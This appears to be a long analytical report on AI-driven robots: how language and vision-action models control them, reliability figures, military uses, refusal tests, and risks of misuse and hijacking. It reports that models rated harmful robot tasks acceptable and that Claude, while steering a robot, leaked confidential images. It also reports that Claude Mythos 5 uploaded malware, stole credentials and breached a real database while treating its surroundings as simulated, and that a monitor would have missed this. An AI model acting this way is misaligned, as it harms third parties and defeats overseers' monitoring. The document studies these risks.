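Surveillance can also prevent violence. Police who read a plotter's messages may stop a bombing, and the case for watching everyone becomes stronger as individuals gain the means to kill more people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) applies this reasoning to an extreme case, in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from simple materials. Among billions of people, a few would have used one, and ordinary policing would have caught some of them too late.

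Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually produce a technology that will very probably devastate civilisation unless governments become far better at preventing its use. One way to prevent its use would be almost perfect preventive policing. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts a human monitor. He does not recommend building this system and accepts that it could help a tyranny entrench itself.

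Critics can reply that nobody knows whether such an invention is coming, while the danger of giving a government these powers is already familiar. Controlling a scarce ingredient may also be enough. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and governments can guard those without listening to every conversation. Amodei shares Bostrom's fear that technology will let small groups cause mass deaths, particularly with biological weapons, but still regards domestic mass surveillance as entirely illegitimate. Bostrom's argument would be much harder to answer, though, if one person could make a weapon unnoticed and without any scarce ingredient.

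Existing programmes suggest that watching chosen suspects works better than watching everyone. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American government watchdog, reviewed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board did find value in another programme, which collected the communications of selected foreigners abroad. Israel had long kept Gaza's residents under extensive surveillance and had used a system for rating suspected militants since 2021, yet it failed to prevent the attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people. That failure does not show that the surveillance never stopped an attack, and agencies often keep their successes secret.

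Better AI might find plots that earlier programmes missed, but it would also flag many innocent people because plotters are so rare. Suppose 100 people in a country of 100 million are planning a massacre, and the software finds 99 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people, roughly 1,000 for every plotter it found. If a match leads only to a closer look by an investigator who needs a judge's permission to go further, most of these innocent people may never notice. A government that arrested everyone flagged would imprison them all.

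## How generative models control robots, and how reliably

Anyone who wants a robot to use force, including a ruler who wants robots to replace police or soldiers, needs software that can turn an order into movement. Until recently, engineers had to program or train a robot separately for almost every job. Generative models, which produce text, images or other output after training on large amounts of data, let a robot take an order in ordinary language and attempt a job that nobody prepared it for. The danger depends partly on how often the robot succeeds.

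### Planning in words and producing movements

In one design, a language model plans in words and calls on separate movement skills. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, SayCan. The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "find an apple" or "go to the table". The language model estimates how likely each skill is to help with the instruction, and a separate estimate gives the robot's chance of carrying out that skill from its current position. The robot multiplies the two numbers and performs the skill with the highest result.

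Suppose someone asks for something to eat while the robot is in a hallway. The language model scores "pick up the apple" at 0.6 and "find an apple" at 0.3. With no apple in sight, the chance of successfully picking one up is 0.1, while the chance of finding one is 0.9. Multiplying the scores by these chances gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes looking for an apple. Once it reaches one, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.8. The result for that skill would then be 0.48, the highest, and the robot would pick up the apple.

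An inspector can read the list and remove skills that look dangerous. But harmless skills can be combined into a harmful plan. For example, a robot that can pick up a kitchen knife and walk to a desk can threaten the person sitting there.

A vision-language-action model outputs the movements itself, so it has no such list. PAISI's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from a new non-profit institute, describes a popular way to build one. Engineers start with a model that handles images and text, reassign the least-used entries in its vocabulary to stand for movements, and train it on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. The model keeps some of its general knowledge, which should help it with new objects. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a robot that has learned to pick up red pencils should be able to pick up blue ones without more training.

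Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that separate planning and control layers have a safety advantage, because people can read the planner's reasoning while a simpler controller enforces physical limits. They also warn that a mismatch between the layers can cause dangerous behaviour that neither would produce alone. A single model avoids that mismatch, but inspectors have less reasoning to read.

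### From a camera image to a motor command

Recent systems often combine the two designs. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model from the American company Physical Intelligence that handles an instruction like this:

1. A language model breaks the order "clean the kitchen" into subtasks and supplies the first, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator draws what the robot's cameras should show once the door is open. The robot can also work without this step.
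3. The main model takes in images from up to four cameras, a few earlier frames from each, the generated picture and the current positions of the robot's joints.
4. A smaller part of the model, the "action expert", starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into a block of 50 actions. Each action is a set of target positions for the joints.
5. A simple controller compares each target with the joint's actual position and drives the motors to close the gap.

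Most of the robots perform 50 actions a second, so a block of 50 covers one second of motion. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 actions, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, before the model starts calculating a new block from new images. Because this calculation takes time, Ai and colleagues trained the model to cope with a delay of up to 12 actions, or 0.24 seconds.

These delays matter when people are near the robot. If a child runs in front of it just after the cameras have supplied a set of images, 0.5 seconds may pass before the next set and another 0.24 before the robot changes its movement. A child running at 3 metres a second covers more than 2 metres in that time. Engineers can add a simpler safeguard that stops the arm without waiting for the model.

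### Which models fit on a robot

A robot can run a model on board only if the model fits in its computer's memory. Engineers can compress each parameter, a number the model learns in training, to 4 bits, or half a byte. A model with 7 billion parameters then takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on a small computer. π0.7, which has about 5 billion parameters, would take up about 2.5 gigabytes. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so robots normally access models of that size over a network.

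The provider of a remote model can read the requests it receives, refuse harmful ones and close an account. It cannot do this for a copy that runs on the robot, even if a hijacker or an armed group gets hold of it. Sinha and colleagues report that many robot foundation models are still too large to run entirely on board. PAISI expects developers to move them on board anyway, because a slow or broken connection can leave a robot without instructions in the middle of a movement.

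Developers can also split the work between a planner, which supplies a new subtask every few seconds, and a model that moves the arms. The planner can be slow and far away, but the model that moves the arms has to respond within a fraction of a second. If the planner's provider refused service, the robot could still move, and a determined user might do the planning instead. Ai and colleagues found that a person could guide π0.7 through unfamiliar jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, by giving it one short instruction at a time.

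Some models that developers use for robots are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify them. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) cites GR00T N1, which NVIDIA presented in 2025 as an open foundation model for humanoids. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. π0.7 itself would be open-weight only if the company also published the parameters it trained.

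A group that starts from an open language model still needs robot data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used more than 100,000 hours of recorded robot movements, about as much as 50 people could record in a year of full-time work. A group that downloads a finished robot model can skip nearly all of this recording.

### What robots could do in late 2026

Robots improved more in the autumn of 2026 than in the whole year before. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August, and then to 43% by late November. General language models now rank first and second in Playground's index, ahead of every model designed for robots. Only months earlier, PAISI had written that language models performed poorly at controlling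 robots directly.

Playground also reports that relative capabilities rose more than ninefold in those three months. The index measures the odds of doing better than an older model, so this does not mean that robots complete nine times as many tasks. If the odds start even, a ninefold rise takes a system from winning half of its comparisons to winning 90%. Playground adds that robots remain slow and that most of the tasks it tracks on real robots are still unsolved.

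A general language model can control a robot by writing code that calls the robot's functions. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of this kind of skill using a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid and ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. This tests adaptability better than repeating a task in a familiar room, but because the robot is simulated, its mistakes can't break its hand or injure anyone.

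Robots still often fail at unfamiliar tasks. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new type of robot. Ai and colleagues admit that they can't always tell which tasks are new, because there is so much training data. The American company Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. A version trained without recordings of human behaviour completed only 9%, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

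These percentages come from the developers and do not all measure the same thing. Figure counted only completed tasks. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports 82.5% on long tasks under unfamiliar conditions, but gives partial credit. A robot that always finished two of the three steps in clearing a table would score 67% without ever clearing the table. The researchers ran each task only ten times, and a robot that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

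Some failures come from misinterpreting the instruction rather than from clumsy movement. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which a robot faced the same four objects each time, so only the instruction distinguished one task from another. One existing model made the same movement whatever the instruction and never succeeded. A modified version succeeded 50% of the time, and 40% when the researchers reworded the instructions. A model like the first could look competent in a demonstration that offered only one sensible task.

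The best robots now have considerable dexterity. Robots controlled by the model π0.7 can make espresso, peel vegetables and fold laundry. With a pair of heavy industrial arms, π0.7 folded shirts successfully 80% of the time, although none of its laundry training data came from those arms. Ten experienced operators, also using those arms to fold shirts for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on controlling a robot "from feet to fingertips" and having several robots work together.

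Long jobs are harder because errors add up. If a job has 20 steps and the robot completes each one 95% of the time, it will finish the whole job only 36% of the time, unless it can notice its mistakes and try again. Memory helps with this, and in March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. A customer that uses the company's models to pack online orders reports that each new version is more reliable. This report is stronger evidence than a staged video, though it comes from a business partner and concerns one kind of work.

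Much of this evidence comes from robot arms that handle objects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (2026) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to navigation. Robots can walk well on rough ground, but a robot that can fold a shirt may be unable to find its way through an unfamiliar building.

A success rate that is too low for a household may be high enough for an attack. Few people would buy a robot that fails to make the bed almost half the time. But if someone sent three robots to do something harmful and each had a 56% chance of success, independently of the others, at least one would succeed 91% of the time. Poor reliability therefore gives only limited protection, although Figure's result does not show that its robots could carry out an attack.

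### Generative AI in weapons

Armies could use the same kinds of model in weapons. *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025) describes three areas where this might help, each with its own risks.

| Area | Possible gain | Possible accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The weapon relates people and objects in a scene, which could help it distinguish soldiers from civilians | Faulty artificial training data leads it to mistake civilians for targets |
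| Communication | It turns a spoken order into a plan, or speaks to enemies who want to surrender | It misinterprets the order and enters enemy territory, or fails to recognise a surrender in an unfamiliar language |
| Adaptation | It uses general knowledge to change its plan when something unexpected happens | It pursues an intermediate goal that its commander did not intend or that the law forbids |

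In the Zaporizhzhia drone attack, a model able to recognize more of the scene than the drone's software could have detected the people nearby and might have aborted the strike. But this would save lives only if the operators wanted to spare people, and the same ability could help a weapon hunt them.

Enemies could also misuse a model by planting false data in its training material or tricking it with carefully worded instructions. Boulanin considers models trained on the open internet especially exposed, because armies cannot easily check all that data.

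Boulanin also describes structural risks, which can arise even when a weapon works as its designers intended. Commanders may lose touch with events on the battlefield, and faster operations may leave them less time to prevent escalation. Holding anyone responsible may also be harder. To use an autonomous weapon lawfully, people need to foresee its effects, keep its operation within the rules and trace the results to whoever was responsible. All of this is difficult with a model whose developers cannot fully explain its behaviour.

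Boulanin thinks generative AI mostly worsens known risks rather than creating fundamentally new ones. That seems right about speed and accountability, but less convincing about orders in ordinary language. The Harpy only matches radar signals, so it cannot misinterpret a sentence. A weapon told to "clear the building" might interpret that as searching the rooms or as killing everyone inside.

In April 2025, Boulanin wrote that the risks appeared to outweigh the benefits and that armies would most likely adopt the technology slowly, through maintenance, navigation and other support work. Models have improved greatly since then, but armies also need evidence that a weapon rarely makes serious mistakes. To be 95% confident that it makes a particular mistake less than once in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 trials without that mistake, under conditions like those of its intended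 use. Military training data causes further delays because the people who label it may need security clearance.

A government at war may not wait. Boulanin points out that Ukraine has relaxed its certification of new systems, and that the Soviet Union deployed satellites it knew were unreliable because it wanted to show that it had them. AI companies may also press for adoption because models are expensive to train and military contracts bring in money.

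The military projects that Boulanin lists are at different stages. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in 2023 to study uses of generative AI. Anthropic joined the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. OpenAI and Anduril agreed to work together on defences against drones, which is closer to a weapon, but a partnership is not evidence of a working system. The most direct reports of use are that the American and Israeli armed forces have used OpenAI's GPT-4 to process intelligence. That makes GPT-4 part of a decision-support system but does not show that a generative model has controlled a weapon in combat. A successful demonstration would not show this either, because the developers choose the target, the terrain and often which attempt to publish.

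### Whether the models refuse harmful instructions

A capable robot is safer if its model refuses to do harm. Azeem and colleagues tested four chatbots from December 2023 on 31 harmful tasks. They told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms and asked it to rate each task as acceptable or unacceptable. In a separate run, they asked only how feasible the tasks were.

| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Share of the 31 tasks | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
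|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 32% | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 26% | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 10% | 7 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 3% | 4 |

All four chatbots accepted taking away someone's wheelchair or other mobility aid, which was Copilot's only failure on acceptability. Wording made a large difference. Every chatbot rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A filter that looks for the names of crimes would miss that instruction. Lindahl (2025) reports that more than one model also rated it acceptable or feasible for the robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife.

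Azeem and colleagues call a system unsafe if it fails even once, much as engineers would ground an aircraft if a critical part failed in an early test. The feasibility ratings are weaker evidence than the acceptability ratings, because a model can correctly judge a crime to be possible and still refuse to help with it. The tests used only text, with no physical robot, and ran once under each condition. The models are three years old, so these failure rates should not be applied to the robots of late 2026.

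PAISI cites a newer experiment which suggests that the problem persists. While steering a robot, Claude photographed confidential material and gave the picture to a user, although it would refuse to reveal such secrets in text. Training a chatbot to refuse in conversation may therefore not be enough when the same model controls a camera or an arm. Sinha and colleagues add that deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, which is standard in tests of other AI systems, is still new in robotics.

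Models may also treat some people as more dangerous than others. In another of Azeem and colleagues' tests, the open-weight model Mistral 7B had to complete a sentence in which a security patrol officer judged a person's risk. It gave "high" risk a probability of at least 70% for people described as Palestinian, Muslim or Middle Eastern, and a much lower probability for people described as British or Japanese. An armed patrol robot with that bias could threaten innocent people without being ordered to.

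### Models that treated real systems as simulated

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to it. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database.

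Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with stronger hints that they were real, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

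None of these tests involved a robot, so the rates don't measure how often a robot would hurt someone. The models had orders to break into a computer, ran without their usual safeguards and worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A small vision-language-action model that produces one second of movement at a time may not reason at all about whether its surroundings are real.

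The findings matter more for a robot with a large language model as its planner. Developers test robots in simulation because real accidents are expensive and dangerous, so a planner could learn to associate risky actions with simulated people. If it then mistook a real warehouse for a simulation, it might drive a forklift at someone. A second AI that checks the planner's written reasoning might not catch the error. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated.

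Military robots would resemble these tests more closely than household robots do, because their users might order them to attack and remove safeguards that get in the way. Clear limits on targets could help with some models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often.

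## Who could acquire or hijack such robots

A robot that follows spoken orders threatens peace only if someone willing to use force can get hold of one. The access argument predicts that many people soon will. It has five premises:

1. Capable robots are becoming cheap enough for individuals and small groups.
2. Anyone can download a capable model or pay to use one.
3. Combining a robot with a model takes little expertise.
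4. Makers' safeguards do not reliably prevent misuse.
5. The combination can do something that a cheap drone with a human pilot cannot.

The last premise matters most because armed groups already have cheap piloted drones. If robots offered them no advantage over those drones, it would hardly matter how easy the robots were to buy.

### Prices and sales

The Chinese company Unitree makes some of the cheapest walking robots.

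| Robot | Price | Battery life | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, four-legged | From $1,600 | 1 to 2 hours | No arms; carries up to 10 kg |
| R1 Air, humanoid | $4,900 | About 1 hour | Arms lift about 2 kg; no dexterous hands; no custom software |
| G1, humanoid | $13,500 | About 2 hours | No custom software |
| G1 EDU, humanoid | $60,000 in one quote | About 2 hours | Costs over four times as much as the basic G1 |

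Unitree advertises the R1 Air at that price before tax and shipping. The R1 is cheaper in China, where Unitree cut the starting price from 39,900 yuan to 29,900, or about $4,300, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). The figures for the robot dog come from iFixit's *Unitree Go2*, a page on a repair website.

But the cheap robots are less capable. The R1 stands 1.23 metres tall, and only its EDU version, whose price Unitree gives on request, lets customers develop their own software or add dexterous hands. Unitree restricts the G1 in the same way. The $60,000 quote in MIT's *JZF F*, a laboratory's equipment page, is for a programmable G1 with hands that can control their grip. Many individuals could therefore afford a robot dog or a small humanoid that walks and waves. A humanoid that can handle objects and be reprogrammed by its owner costs as much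 as an expensive car, so an armed group could afford one more easily than a lone attacker could.

Humanoid robot prices have fallen quickly. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that Unitree sold five humanoids in 2023 at nearly 600,000 yuan each. In the first three quarters of 2025, the average was 167,600 yuan, or roughly $24,000, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). Part of the fall reflects a switch to smaller models, so the price of a full-size humanoid may not have dropped as much.

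From 2023 to 2025, Unitree sold about six times as many robot dogs as humanoids (33,294 versus 5,632), according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Its humanoid production has since risen sharply, reaching a total of around 18,000 by 12 August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

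Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from the market analysts Counterpoint in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports about 13,000 for all of 2025. However, counts vary widely. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a world total of about 19,100, and Counterpoint Research gives more than 22,000. The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at over 40,000, according to Liao (2026) in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. One possible reason is that some counts include wheeled humanoids and others don't.

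Few of these machines do hard physical work yet. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performance, research and recording training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Sales figures are therefore a poor guide to how many robots could carry out a difficult task for an attacker.

### Getting a model and making it work

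Capable models are easy to get. *HWAM* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, lists the open-source model OpenVLA and later versions of NVIDIA's GR00T, and *From Foundation to Application* (2026) cites an open model from Xiaomi that runs in real time. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) notes that the performance of these models in unfamiliar settings still depends on what their robot training data covered.

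Paid services became a serious alternative in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model that can direct a robot arm without a second model trained on robot data. An OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and it painted the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture (Williams, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, 2026). In another test, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (*机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？*, 2026).

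Progress since then has been fast. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. ifeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, 41.2%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

Speed remains a serious weakness. In tests described in Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds for each round of calculation, and putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55. When someone had it directly control a four-legged robot's walking, at 50 commands a second, it lasted five seconds. Engineers can avoid this by leaving fast movements to other software. Leiphone's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」* describes how Stanford researchers packaged the G1's navigation, grasping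 and balance into ready-made functions that GPT-6 can call.

All this makes it much easier to combine a robot with a model, because the user no longer has to collect data and train a model for each job. The people in these examples were mostly robotics professionals, so the examples don't yet show that an amateur could do it. Anthropic is trying to track how much help a person needs. Since August 2025 it has tested Claude on a Unitree robot dog and a DJI drone to find out when the model could operate a robot from start to finish, according to Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026).

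### What armed groups have done with open technology

Armed groups such as Islamic State have misused commercial drones, along with open-source software such as QGround, for almost a decade, according to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026). They have used them for war and terrorist attacks in the Middle East, and to get around no-fly zones.

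States have done the same. Ukrainian companies that build one-way attack drones widely use Betaflight, a free program that keeps a multi-rotor drone stable in flight. ROS, the standard open software among robot researchers, now has a military version. Righetti and Boulanin argue that people who publish software can't control who uses it or why. They do not regard every military use as misuse, and many people would call Ukraine's use of Betaflight legitimate self-defence.

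Companies that sell hardware have the same problem. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, says it opposes any weaponisation of its products, but states and armed groups have used them on a massive scale (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025). *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* compares this to Toyota's experience ten years earlier, when its pick-up trucks became the favourite vehicles of Islamic State. Unitree likewise asks buyers of the R1 on its website not to make dangerous modifications, but this does not stop anyone who intends harm.

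Boulanin and colleagues argue that AI adds new dangers, even though violent people have always used civilian goods, as in the Toyota comparison. They say AI lowers the skill that some harmful acts require, lets people carry them out on a larger scale and may create new kinds of harm. Their main examples are fake recordings, cyberattacks and the design of toxic molecules. None involves a robot, so they support the general claim about AI better than the claim about machines with arms and legs.

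Righetti and Boulanin call general AI models for robots increasingly "misuse-ready" because they take less engineering to repurpose. To misuse a farm robot whose software can only recognise weeds, someone would have to collect new images, retrain the software and rewrite the part that decides what to do. A general model that already recognises most objects, works on several kinds of robot and accepts written orders may need only a new order. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that users can abuse a robot that follows any free-form command in more ways than a robot with one job.

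Righetti and Boulanin consider finished, well-documented software more dangerous than a theoretical paper, and flight-control software more dangerous than an open-source surgical robot, because a drone can travel to its victims. They think that any motivated person or group could build a crude mobile weapon from commercial parts, whereas nuclear and biological weapons remain out of reach for almost everyone. They still oppose closing off research in general and propose measures such as training, risk assessment and limits on high-risk material. All their examples of misuse by armed groups involve flying drones. They have strong evidence that drones are spreading, but extending it to humanoids is still a forecast.

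*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that malicious users can subvert the makers' safeguards on commercially available robots.

### What a robot would add to a cheap drone

Even if a violent group could get a robot, a model and someone to connect them, it would still do better with a piloted drone for many purposes. The Go2 walks at 2.5 metres a second, so it would take over 13 minutes to travel 2 kilometres. A drone flying at 15 metres a second would take just over two minutes and could pass over walls, fences and rivers. Its pilot also makes better judgements than most robots can, and losing one drone costs little.

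An AI model could free an armed group from needing a pilot for every robot, and if the model ran on board, there would be no radio link to jam. These advantages come from the model rather than the robot's body, so a flying drone can gain them too, as the Molniya attacks in Zaporizhzhia showed. Anthropic has tested Claude on both a drone and a robot dog. The concern therefore extends to models in any mobile machine, including the drones that armed groups already own.

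A secret group could be much harder to detect if it needed fewer people. Suppose each member of a plot has a 5% chance of leading the police to it, independently of the others. The police would have a 64% chance of finding a plot with 20 members, but only about a 10% chance with two. This advantage is smaller if the two people have to buy 20 robots, since an unusual order can also attract attention.

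A humanoid robot with good hands could do a person's physical work, such as opening doors, climbing stairs, carrying supplies and repairing other machines. These abilities would be of little use in a single attack on an outdoor target, but much more useful for searching buildings, guarding prisoners or holding a town, all of which need people on the spot for weeks or months. How useful a robot would be therefore depends heavily on who has it.

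| Actor | What a robot with a frontier model might add | What limits it most |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Threats or assaults from a distance | Money, lack of explosives, and purchase and account records that police can trace |
| Armed group | Carrying, searching and guarding with fewer recruits | Charging, spare parts and repairs |
| Small state | Guards and labour for an army short of soldiers | Dependence on foreign parts, models and updates |
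| Major power | A ground force that could occupy territory with fewer soldiers | Reliability, electricity and technicians |

An individual who wants to kill many people usually has the most trouble getting explosives or another weapon, and owning a robot does not solve that problem. Robotics Press' *Unitree Robotics files for $610 million IPO as humanoid robot sales surge* reports that US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher mounted on a Unitree robot dog in 2023. The site is a weak source, but even if the account is accurate, the marines already had the launcher. A robot could still help someone stalk or frighten a person without going near them. A cheap drone with a camera can do some of this, though only outdoors or through a window.

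An armed group has more money and may already have explosives, but it has to keep its machines running. A robot with a one-hour battery needs a power supply nearby, which is hard to arrange for a group that moves every night. If a knee motor fails, someone needs the right part and the skill to fit it. A drone that makes a single flight avoids most of these problems, which is one reason such groups like drones. Robots would help more with work behind the front, such as unloading trucks, because a group can set up chargers and a workshop there.

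Maintenance could become the main problem for a small state that wanted to replace soldiers with robots. Suppose it wants 1,000 G1 robots on guard day and night, and each works for two hours and then charges for two. It would need 2,000 robots, which would cost $27 million at the basic price or $120 million at the price of MIT's programmable version. Many governments could afford that. But the robots would work a total of 24,000 hours a day, so if each needed a repair after every 200 hours of work, technicians would have to make 120 repairs a day. The state might also depend on a foreign company for parts and software, and that company's government could stop the supply during a war.

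A major power could build its own robots, train its own models and protect its supplies. It also gains the least from ordinary attack robots, because it already has missiles, aircraft and drones. But it lacks a way to occupy a country without putting thousands of soldiers in danger, which cheap drones cannot provide. Reliable humanoids would therefore add most to the power of states that are already strong. Perlo and colleagues observed in 2025 that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat, so this remains a prediction.

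Poor reliability limits all four actors, but it matters most to an army that must guard a town every night. Individuals and armed groups also have to avoid detection, and a humanoid walking alone down a street at night still attracts attention. It will attract less as robots become common. According to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), most of the growth in shipments in the third quarter of 2026 came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops.

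The access argument, that robots will spread force to people who have little of it now, is therefore weaker than it first appears. Individuals would gain least from a humanoid robot, and armed groups can already do much of their remote fighting with drones. The argument would be stronger if robots could work for days without a technician's help, or if an attacker could use a robot already inside the right building.

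### Taking control of other people's robots

The clearest advantage a robot could have over a cheap drone is that a hijacker does not have to buy, transport or hide it. A household robot is already inside the home, and its owner keeps it charged and repaired. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the research institute RAND, compares a hijacked robot to an insider threat, such as an employee who secretly works for an enemy.

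Vermeer and colleagues count driverless cars, delivery vehicles and drones as robots, as well as humanoids. They set out what different actors might do with machines that they had taken over:

| Actor | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking people and their families; extortion | Lone or occasional assaults | A mass-casualty attack | None listed |
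| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opposing groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
| Adversary states | Stalking or threatening leaders, key staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |

These are possible effects, with no estimate of how likely each one is, and they require very different abilities. One drone with a camera is enough to stalk a politician, while general warfare would take thousands of machines that worked together and kept operating after the authorities responded. Evidence that someone can hijack a single robot would therefore support the effects on the left side of the table much more than those on the right.

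Vermeer and colleagues' most detailed scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to oil and gas storage tanks, while other hijacked vehicles and locomotives block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of America's container shipping capacity. They add that people would stop trusting robots afterwards. If robots had taken over much of the repair work by then, too few trained people might be left to rebuild the port.

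Most of the machines in this scenario are vehicles and drones, so it would be possible with few or no humanoids. It also needs a large supply of explosives, which someone would have to obtain and load into the hijacked vehicles without the police noticing. Blocking roads is easier because a stopped vehicle is enough. A hijacker without explosives might therefore cause serious disruption, but far less destruction than Vermeer and colleagues describe.

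### One software update away

Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. The concern is that manufacturers send new software to all their robots over the internet, as Unitree does with the R1, so an attacker who controlled those updates could change every robot at once. Whether that would be catastrophic depends on several assumptions.

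One assumption is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree on when this will happen. An attacker would need something close to AGI to direct thousands of different machines through a complicated attack without thousands of human operators. Simple sabotage needs much less, since ordinary software could order every hijacked car to stop.

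The machines must also share a weakness. If every maker used different software, an attacker would have to break into each system separately. Suppose there are 100,000 robots and each maker's software has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, independently of the others. If one company made all the robots, there would be a 10% chance that an attacker could reach all 100,000. If ten companies made 10,000 each, the average number at risk would be the same, but the chance that all 100,000 were at risk would be one in ten billion.

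The market for humanoids is closer to the dangerous case. By Counterpoint's count, five companies shipped 86% of the humanoids in the first half of 2026, and AGIBOT alone shipped 9,700. Different brands may also share components. Righetti and Boulanin mention that unknown people tried to hide a backdoor, a secret way into a system, in a program distributed with the Linux operating system. They also cite a survey in which most ROS users admitted that they invested too little in cybersecurity. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded shows how software from a shared repository can spread an attack, though this was still a very long way from controlling millions of robots.

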